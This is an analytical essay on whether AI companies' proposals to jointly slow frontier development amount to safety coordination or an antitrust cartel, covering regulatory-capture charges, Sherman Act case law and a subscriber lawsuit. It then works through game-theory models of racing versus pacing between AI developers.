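Rival companies that agree not to compete are usually called a cartel. Two petrol stations on the same road face a prisoner's dilemma because both would earn more if they kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. Drivers benefit when the stations don't cooperate, and competition law exists to prevent such cooperation. The US Justice Department offers not to prosecute the first cartel member that confesses, which puts members in a position much like that of the two prisoners in Tucker's story.

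A game table that lists only the developers' payoffs leaves out the effects on everyone else. Critics of coordinated restraint say that if AI companies agreed to slow down, they would be protecting themselves from competition at everyone else's expense, whatever they intended.

### What rivalry does for everyone else

The race has benefited customers so far. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data in which the price of AI text processing fell 34-fold, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. If the same drop had taken twice as long, at a steady percentage rate, the price would have fallen only about sixfold by then, to $2.90.

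Rivalry also limits any one company's power. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers can leave a domineering company, as foragers could leave a bully, if they have an alternative. A deal that kept every developer in its current position would leave customers with fewer alternatives.

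The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wanted big AI companies to build as fast as they could, but without a government-protected cartel, and he wanted startups and open-source developers to be free to compete with them. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) note in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that he has also suggested that slowing AI down is akin to murder. He reasons that AI will save lives, so people will die if it is delayed. This argument leaves out the deaths from any accident that a delay might have prevented.

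The price figures aren't conclusive either. Better chips and software account for some of the fall in prices, and companies could agree not to build stronger models while still competing to make the current ones cheaper.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to control an industry end up serving the companies in it. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of seeking it. According to Fortune (2026), the charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would shut out startups and open models. Sacks repeated the accusation when Amodei outlined a federal law in November. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

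A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose outside audits and embedded evaluators cost any developer $50 million a year. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026. It would pay about 0.14% of that revenue, while a startup with revenue of $100 million would pay half. Sacks adds that a big lab has a single family of models to test, while other businesses are building many small custom ones. If testing cost $1 million per model, a lab with three models would pay $3 million, and a thousand businesses with five models each would pay $5 billion in total.

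Amodei answers that the laws he supports exempt small companies. Lawfare reports that his examples are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which set a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute how much this helps them. In the example above, a company that grew past the threshold would suddenly owe a tenth of its revenue. A charge that rose with revenue would avoid that jump. Small open-weight models are a harder case, because exempting them leaves any danger they pose unaddressed, while covering them burdens newcomers in the way Sacks describes.

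The Italian newspaper Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the accusation with a comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of principle and the bootleggers because the bans closed the legal shops. The newspaper argues that Amodei is both Baptist and bootlegger, since Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators and wants governments to impose them on its rivals. But a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for the same thing, so the request alone is not evidence of either motive.

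The same suspicion appears across the political spectrum. *The Little Tech Agenda*, which Ben Horowitz wrote with his business partner Andreessen in 2024, calls bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. The two men invest in startups, so they would also profit from the rules they prefer. Cory Doctorow, a left-wing writer and fierce critic of big technology companies, argued in *The Economist* in 2019 that forcing internet platforms to police everything their users post would suit the platforms in the long run. They would lose some profit but would no longer need to fear small rivals, which could not afford the same systems. Doctorow called for tougher competition law instead.

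Brennan and colleagues worry instead about capture through weak rules, so loosening the rules to ease Sacks's worry would make theirs worse. Their example is Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and relied on optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. They fear that a mild federal AI law would have a similar effect by blocking stricter state laws.

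### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry should not design its own restraints, because even well-meaning leaders will favour rules that suit their companies and revise them when they become inconvenient. He thinks Amodei is sincere, and he calls the race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, many will eventually apply for engineering jobs. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that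 audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises a similar doubt about METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that some of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. Such ties are a good reason to let someone other than the companies choose the evaluators, even though they don't show that METR's judgments are wrong.

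Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects on behalf of developers and countries outside the leading group. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes him saying that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" cannot write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver".

Karpf would rather see regulators enforce existing laws, and cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in support. Regulators could do this without the industry's permission. But such enforcement often follows an injury, so it is a poor safeguard against an irreversible accident.

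### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means they don't ask whether the agreement did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

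A joint promise to improve AI more slowly could count as a limit on output. The firm thinks that if a court saw the promise as only that, a safety justification would probably not make it legal. Companies would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each chose its own timetable.

AI companies that say racing is too dangerous would be making much the same argument that the National Society of Professional Engineers made to the Supreme Court in 1978. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, and it said that engineers who won work by bidding low would cut corners and people would get hurt. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous in this way, because Congress had already chosen competition. It told the engineers to take their case to Congress.

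Safety standards can still be lawful. Private bodies often write building and electrical codes, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. The procedure matters a great deal, as the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) showed. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that a widely used fire-safety code would approve plastic pipe. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers said burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which might have been a genuine concern, but they lost in court because they had packed the vote instead of persuading impartial experts.

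Some cooperation between AI companies is probably already legal under antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it to sharing technical information about cyberattacks, which a 2014 government statement said was unlikely to break the law. By that reasoning, companies could exchange incident reports and warnings about flaws in their models. Talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of progress carry more legal risk.

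Even a useful safety project can favour its members. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, describes Project Glasswing, a consortium Anthropic set up to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Members got exclusive access to a model that Anthropic described as far more capable than any public system. There was good reason to keep such a model from criminals, but the restriction also denied companies outside the consortium the best tool available.

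### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after the chief executives' public calls for pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google. They filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. Their main claim, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), is that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

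Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object to a private agreement, which they trace to July, when employees of several leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Companies that only react to one another's announcements do not usually break section 1, and several executives praising the same essay on the same day is not obviously an agreement. The companies' own words may help the plaintiffs, though. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for its share sale as saying that, apart from admitting embedded evaluators, the company will pace development only if the whole industry does. Offering to hold back if others do is sensible in a stag hunt, but someone proposing a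 cartel might make the same offer.

The case is still at an early stage. A judge refused to let SpaceXAI split off the claims against it and send them to private arbitration, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). In early December, a column in the Argentine outlet Infobae said that the court had not yet ruled on the merits. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models four days after the suit began. Those releases would be odd behaviour for a price cartel, but they are little evidence either way on this claim, which concerns how fast the models improve.

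### Should companies wait for an exemption?

Amodei thinks some coordination needs government help. He suggested in September that officials mediate talks between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for them or an antitrust exemption before starting work.

Altman's and Amodei's positions are compatible. Altman is right about measures a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, monitoring its models or delaying a release. Amodei is right that a shared speed limit is legally risky. But even safety work that needs no legal exemption can make a company fall behind in the race, and a shared limit would remove that disadvantage.

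Officials have been wary of an antitrust exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any company with a concern. The department could publish guidance or review a particular plan in advance, but customers could still sue, and those who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

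Only Congress can grant a full exemption. According to Infobae, a bipartisan bill from July would let companies agree to delays over certain risks if they told the Justice Department first. The bill has stalled and will expire when the new Congress arrives in January. Even if it passed, the companies would decide how much to slow down, whereas the government would decide under a direct legal order. A court could also order a slowdown. In November, four non-profits asked a San Francisco judge to stop new models until safety measures catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Most of the same companies therefore face claims both that they agreed to slow down and that they haven't slowed down enough.

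### What competition cannot fix

Competition works well when buyers and sellers bear the consequences of their own deals. If factories can dump waste in a river for free, competition between them lowers prices and makes the river dirtier. AI is similar if a cheaper or faster model endangers people who never bought it. Suppose a slowdown costs customers $100 billion but cuts the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth the cost because it prevents $200 billion of expected harm, and it would break even at half a percentage point. Nobody knows the true figures, but customers' losses are only part of the calculation.

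Competition also cannot prevent dominance if the race to superintelligence ends with a winner that nobody can challenge. Andreessen's argument is strongest if AI stays an ordinary market in which rivals keep overtaking the leaders.

Public rules can also bind the companies that asked for them. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. This would hold back the leaders most, because they have the strongest models to build with. In its share filing, Anthropic warned investors that the rules it promotes could slow its growth. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so this is only weak evidence that the rules would hurt Anthropic.

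Open procedures would make it harder for firms to use safety limits to divide the market. A standards body could publish its drafts, give votes to newcomers and members of the public, and keep prices and customers off the agenda. These steps would not guarantee good rules, but they would give outsiders a chance to notice if someone packed a meeting with supporters.

### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

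Since a sincere company and a scheming one may ask for the same agreement, its terms and effects are better evidence than its members' speeches. Outsiders could check at least seven things:

| What to check | Points to safety | Points to protecting incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Named dangerous abilities or untested training methods | Prices, customers or product improvement in general |
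| Models kept inside a company | The limits cover them | The limits cover only public releases |
| How a limit ends | A developer passes a published test | The members decide |
| Newcomers | Anyone who passes the test may compete, at a cost that fits their size | Newcomers need the leaders' consent or pay the same as a giant |
| Evaluators | A public body appoints them | The companies choose and can dismiss them |
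| Liability | Companies still pay for harm they cause | Following the rules protects them from lawsuits |
| Prices of existing models | They keep falling | They stop falling once the agreement begins |

No single row is decisive, since prices, for example, might stop falling because chips are scarce. The row on internal models is especially important because an agreement that limited only releases would let the leading firms pull further ahead in private while their customers and smaller rivals waited.

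Amodei's November proposals score fairly well on that row because the 60-to-90-day wait applies to work inside the company. They also score well on liability because he says that obeying an AI law should not shield a company from paying for harm. Embedded evaluators that the companies choose score badly. OpenAI's proposal from the same day is hard to score because, as Infobae points out, it has no number, deadline or referee and gives the government no role. An earlier OpenAI plan was more specific, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it described how federal law would override state laws far more fully than how anyone would measure danger or set thresholds.

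## When racing pays and when restraint does, in formal models

If AI companies that cared only about their own profits would hold back once the danger was high enough, they could avoid a race without an agreement to slow down. Game theorists and economists have modeled when this would happen. Their answers differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about how often developers make decisions, how much coming first is worth, and whether one developer's caution makes anyone safer.

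### A single choice between speed and safety

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random from 0 to µ, with every level equally likely. Each team then chooses once how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

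A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

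s = µ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A large µ makes the race safer because differences in skill then decide most races, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

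| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it risks less by being careless. Enmity between teams adds to the danger by making it worse to lose. Knowing how capable each team is can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut back on safety to stay ahead.

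Sometimes, though, more information lowers the risk. If µ and e are both 0.5, two teams cause a disaster 78% of the time when each knows only its own skill, but 67% of the time when each also knows the other's. More teams can also help. If skill matters a lot (µ = 10, with e = 1) and each team knows only its own, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only unskilled teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be unskilled than the best of two.

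The model's weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so a small lead usually improves a team's chances without guaranteeing a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added this luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, using a number for how decisive a lead is. In their main example, open knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when that number is above 6. At 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 65% of the time, and a team 0.5 ahead wins 95% of the time. If leads matter less than this, teams that know they are close are still reluctant to cut corners, because doing so might cause a disaster and might not win the race.

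Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When losers can too, the race becomes more dangerous, because each team's caution partly protects the others, so each team leaves more of the safety work to the others. In a summary of their research, they noted that leading AI labs regularly published their results and still invested heavily in safety, which the original model does not predict. This is only weak evidence for their version, since the labs may have had other reasons to invest in safety.

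### How near the prize is

A developer that expects to meet the same rival many times has more reason to be careful. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when this is enough to keep developers careful. In their model, pairs of developers race to finish a long series of steps. A careful developer pays a cost c in every round and moves at speed 1, while a careless one pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1. Each round, the two split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first also wins a prize B. A developer that is careless throughout has probability p of losing everything to a disaster. It may also be caught in any round and earn nothing from that round.

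Developers can be always careful, always careless, or conditionally careful (playing tit for tat). Over time, they tend to imitate those who earn more.

When the prize is near, it matters far more than the revenue along the way. Two careful developers finish together and split it. So do two careless ones, but they finish s times as fast, so their average payoff per round is (1 − p)s times as large. Both would therefore be better off careful if (1 − p)s < 1, which means

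p > 1 − 1/s

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 33%.

Carefulness needs a higher risk than that to spread by imitation. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for a total of ½. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, for a total of 1½, which we then multiply by (1 − p)s. Carefulness does better if ½ > 1½(1 − p)s, or

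p > 1 − 1/(3s)

At s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers tend to become careless even though they would all earn more by being careful. In simulations with a 75% risk, the population was careless 81% of the time in the long run. At a 90% risk, carelessness disappeared. The gap between the thresholds grows with the number of competitors, because one careless developer is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold is 94%.

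Reciprocity does not help here, because a developer that is careful only as long as its rival is careful falls behind in the first round and cannot catch up by matching the rival's speed afterwards.

If the prize is very far away, losing one round hardly matters compared with the revenue from later rounds. Suppose the market is worth 4 in each round, safety costs 1, and careless developers are never caught. Always being careful then does better than always being careless only if the risk of disaster is above 64%, while conditional carefulness does better than always being careless if the risk is above 25%.

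The weakest part of the model is how it assigns the losses from a disaster. A conditionally careful developer with a careless rival is careless itself from the second round on, but Han and colleagues leave that risk out of its payoff. A careless developer's disaster also does not hurt a careful rival. That assumption might fit a failed product, but not AI that escapes human control. If a disaster ruined both sides, the thresholds would rise to 50% for conditional carefulness and 74% for constant carefulness. Reciprocity would still help, but only if the technology were much more dangerous.

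Developers' beliefs about how near the prize is can matter as much as how near it really is. Han and colleagues warn that announcing that human-level AI is imminent could speed up the race and make developers less careful. They also point out that if the risk is below the lower threshold, forcing developers to be careful makes them worse off. But their calculation covers only the developers, so it can't show that such rules would be a mistake for the public.

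### Racing ahead of safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed whenever they like, and make the danger depend on how far AI has got ahead of safety work. Their model has four main parts:

- **Capability:** at every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds.
- **Safety threshold:** this is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
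- **Hazard:** this is the rate at which a disaster can strike. It is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold and positive once that firm is above it. A hazard of 0.02 means roughly a 2% chance of disaster each year.
- **Profit:** a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns e^(αA − βB), where e is now the mathematical constant. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.

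Pacing in this model means advancing at speed g, so that AI stays level with safety. To compare pacing with racing, suppose both firms start at the threshold, with g = 0.5, α − β = 0.04 and a discount rate of r = 0.10 a year. An income that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today.

If both firms pace, their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 a year, so pacing is worth

1/(0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5

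If both race, profits grow by 0.04 a year, but each year's profit arrives only if there has been no disaster yet. A constant hazard h therefore works like a higher discount rate, and racing is worth

1/(0.10 − 0.04 + h) = 1/(0.06 + h)

Racing is worth 16.7 with no hazard, 14.3 with a hazard of 1% a year, 12.5 at 2%, which is the same as pacing, and 9.1 at 5%. The break-even hazard equals the extra growth that racing brings, (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.

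Below 2%, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, because either can race and get at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever its rival does. The threat of retaliation supported cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it cannot deter racing here because the punishment would be a race, which both firms prefer to pacing.

A hazard of just under 2% a year adds up to about an 18% chance of disaster within a decade. Two firms that fully understood this risk would still race, because they count their own lost profits but not the harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

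### Why both may race when both prefer to pace

Above 2%, both firms would rather both slow down than both race. Racing may still be an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone may lose ground. As in the stag hunt, each firm might race because it expects the other to.

To see when that expectation keeps a race going, imagine a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, while its rival races no matter what. If the leader paces for a while, it avoids the hazard h, because the rival has not yet caught up. But its own progress slows by 1 − g, so its profit grows more slowly by (1 − g)α. Its rival keeps advancing, so the leader gets nothing back. Racing is therefore still its best reply unless

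h > (1 − g)α

We need α itself for this condition, not just α − β. If α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, and Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives three ranges:

| Constant hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| From 2% to 5% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

The upper cutoff is higher because a firm loses less on balance when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. In both cases it gives up some of its own growth, but when its rival also slows, it escapes some of the damage from the rival's progress.

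Firms can still race under "pacing only". The theorem compares complete plans, and each firm's plan has to be its best choice from every position the game could reach. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it. Both firms also race if AI has got too far ahead of safety.

This last part of the plan shows why delaying a pause is dangerous. Suppose the two firms are level but already past the threshold. If they stop, their profits stop growing, and the models they have built remain dangerous until safety work catches up. At a hazard of 3% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 2.6 years. At 5%, the limit is nearly 6 years. Two firms that would have paced from the threshold may therefore race if they first consider pacing a few years after passing it.

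When safety work is faster, companies lose less by holding back. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, pacing firms can move at three-quarters of full speed, and both cutoffs fall by half, to 1% and 2.5% a year. Money for safety research can therefore make AI less dangerous at any given level and also reduce what companies lose by waiting for that research.

But the model's treatment of safety is also its weakest point. The threshold moves at a fixed speed, and both firms always know where it is. Real developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, and they decide how much safety research to fund. A pause could slow the threshold too if researchers need the strongest models to make progress on safety, but a race could slow it even more if safety research has to compete with product launches for chips and staff.

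### When it helps to know what a rival is doing

Openness about rivals increases danger in much of Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's, mainly because competitors learn different things and differ in how they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, each team chooses its level of safety once, after learning how skilled its rival is. If the two are close in skill, each knows that a small cut in safety could win the race, and neither can respond to the other's cut. In Fudenberg and Koh's repeated game, a firm learns what its rival has done in time to retaliate.

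Secrecy can also lead a developer that is ahead to fear it is behind. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a mistake the Soviets encouraged by boasting that they were producing missiles like sausages. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the United States built missiles quickly, then found in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

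AI companies have stronger models internally than the public can see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival cannot see the new capability until it is deployed, so a firm can break an agreement and race in secret for the whole lag. By the time its rival finds out, the firm leads by (1 − g)L. The rival can then start racing too, but if both race at full speed, the lead remains.

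With α = 0.10, β = 0.06 and the other numbers as before, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 2.2% a year | About 10 months |
| 2.5% a year | About 2.2 years |
| 3% a year | About 4.8 years |
| 5% a year or more | Any lag |

Secrecy does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better than racing, because even a small gain from cheating is then enough to make racing the better choice. These figures may also be too optimistic, because the model assumes that new capabilities bring neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys them. A real company could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so a secret lead could keep growing.

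Embedded evaluators would shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This makes an agreement possible but does not ensure that firms adopt one, because it is still an equilibrium for all firms to race, whatever the lag.

Faster information can even hinder restraint when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem in a simpler game between two firms. Each firm can stop for good, and its rival learns of the decision after a random delay. The danger ends once both have stopped. If the firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to respond in time.

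Now suppose some firms would never stop, and a firm can't tell whether its rival is one of them. If checking on the rival took a long time, the firm might be willing to stop at an agreed moment. If checking were quick, it would rather keep racing until it saw the rival stop, but a rival that thought the same way would never stop first. If checking were faster still, the firm could safely stop first, because a reasonable rival would see this and follow almost at once.

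In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, but impossible if it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3. If news arrives faster than that, two willing firms are likely to stop. The example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, with disaster expected after about one period of racing, so we can learn little about AI from the exact numbers. But the middle range is a problem for designing inspections, because a moderate improvement in monitoring could prevent firms from stopping together when they otherwise might have, even if a much larger improvement would help them stop.

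### What a prize for coming first adds

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* never reach a finish line. A large prize for coming first would give each firm another reason to hurry. The economist Li Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of a race comes from such a prize in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In one model, three labs are developing AI during a dangerous "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. An extra month of delay reduces the total hazard because it gives safety research more time. A lab slows down until another month would reduce the hazard by too little to justify what the lab thinks it would lose by waiting.

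If one rule bound all three labs, a month would cost them only the usual discount for getting money later, which Gan sets at 0.25%. They would slow down until another month reduced the cumulative hazard by only that much. A lab racing on its own demands a much larger reduction:

- It pays the same 0.25% discount.
- It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, because the other labs bear the rest. The reduction therefore has to be three times as large, which adds 0.50%.
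- It becomes less likely to win the prize if it arrives later than its rivals, which adds 7.5%.

These come to about 8.3%. The three labs race through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the prize did not depend on speed, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12%. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

We shouldn't take this as a measurement of what drives real AI companies. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The prize explains most of the race partly because nothing else in the model could. The order of the calculation also matters, because the contest and the hazard that labs don't count make each other worse. If each lab had to count all the hazard from its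 own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. Gan finds that requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because the labs respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects September's White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before. One lab's promise to slow down does much less than a rule that slows every lab, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

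Openness also has a different role in this model. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. Real companies keep some research private and publish the rest late, so this result helps explain the race more than it offers a way to end it. The model also leaves out the help that publishing would give foreign rivals.

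In this model too, adding competitors raises the chance of catastrophe, from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. They identify a market size above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

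The least hopeful result comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which players race no matter how bad the disaster would be. The potential disaster lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whether it waits or deploys, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose someone will deploy dangerous AI this year regardless, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever does it. A developer that waits still faces the 40% risk and also loses the prize, so it would have no more reason to wait if the disaster were ten times worse.

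This contradicts Fudenberg and Koh only if one developer's restraint can make a disaster less likely. In their model it can, because a leader can hold the frontier at the safety threshold for a while, and its rival may then hold back too. Caution can also be worthwhile if the danger depends on how careful the winner is, as in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two states. An executive who says that somebody else will build the same thing just as dangerously is denying both possibilities. That is a strong claim for a company that leads the field or is unusually careful, but it is more believable for one of several equally careless companies that are level with one another.

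### Wanting to win for its own sake

None of these models assumes that developers love power. If developers want to be ahead for its own sake as well as for profit, their payoffs change in ways that are easy to calculate.

If the leaders of two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model enjoy being ahead and hate being behind, we can represent this by adding the same amount to both α and β. Each firm then gains more from its own progress and loses more from its rival's. Adding 0.10, for example, raises α from its earlier value of 0.10 to 0.20 and β from 0.06 to 0.16.

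The difference between them is still 0.04, because two firms that race side by side stay level and neither gets any pleasure from being ahead. Pacing together therefore still beats racing together at any hazard above 2% a year. But the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, doubles from 5% to 10%. At a hazard of 7%, two firms could stay locked in a race only if they wanted rank as well as profit.

Making progress in secret also becomes more tempting. At a hazard of 3%, the longest lag that still allows pacing falls from 4.8 years to about 1.6. Leaders who love to win can therefore still benefit from an agreement, but they need faster inspections to keep it.

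In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a love of winning works like extra enmity. Suppose a team with an enmity of 0.5 gets a bonus of 1 for winning, on top of the 1 it already gets for a working AI. Its own success is now worth 2 to it, while a rival's is still worth 0.5, or a quarter as much, so its enmity has in effect risen to 0.75. If there are two such teams, µ is 1 and neither knows its own or its rival's skill, the bonus raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%.

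The bonus cannot raise enmity above 1, however large it is, because a team that causes a disaster does not get to enjoy its victory. Enmity above 1 would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's success, and someone with that preference would not slow down just because the race was dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but leave it out of their model.

A love of winning does more damage when there is a single prize. In Gan's model, doubling the value each of the three labs places on the prize pushes them all to maximum speed. They then finish in under 15 months, with an 81% chance of catastrophe.

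All the calculations for Fudenberg and Koh's model started with two firms that were level. If one firm is ahead, the pacing plan can require it to wait while the other catches up. An executive who wants only profit will agree to wait if the extra safety is worth more than the lost income, but for one who wants to be ahead, giving up the lead is a further loss.

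## How people and language models behave in race experiments

We cannot learn from formal models how many people love being ahead for its own sake, but experiments can help. Researchers can have volunteers race each other in a game and look for signs that the volunteers race because they like risk, want to rank above others, or are reacting to a rival.

### A race between strangers

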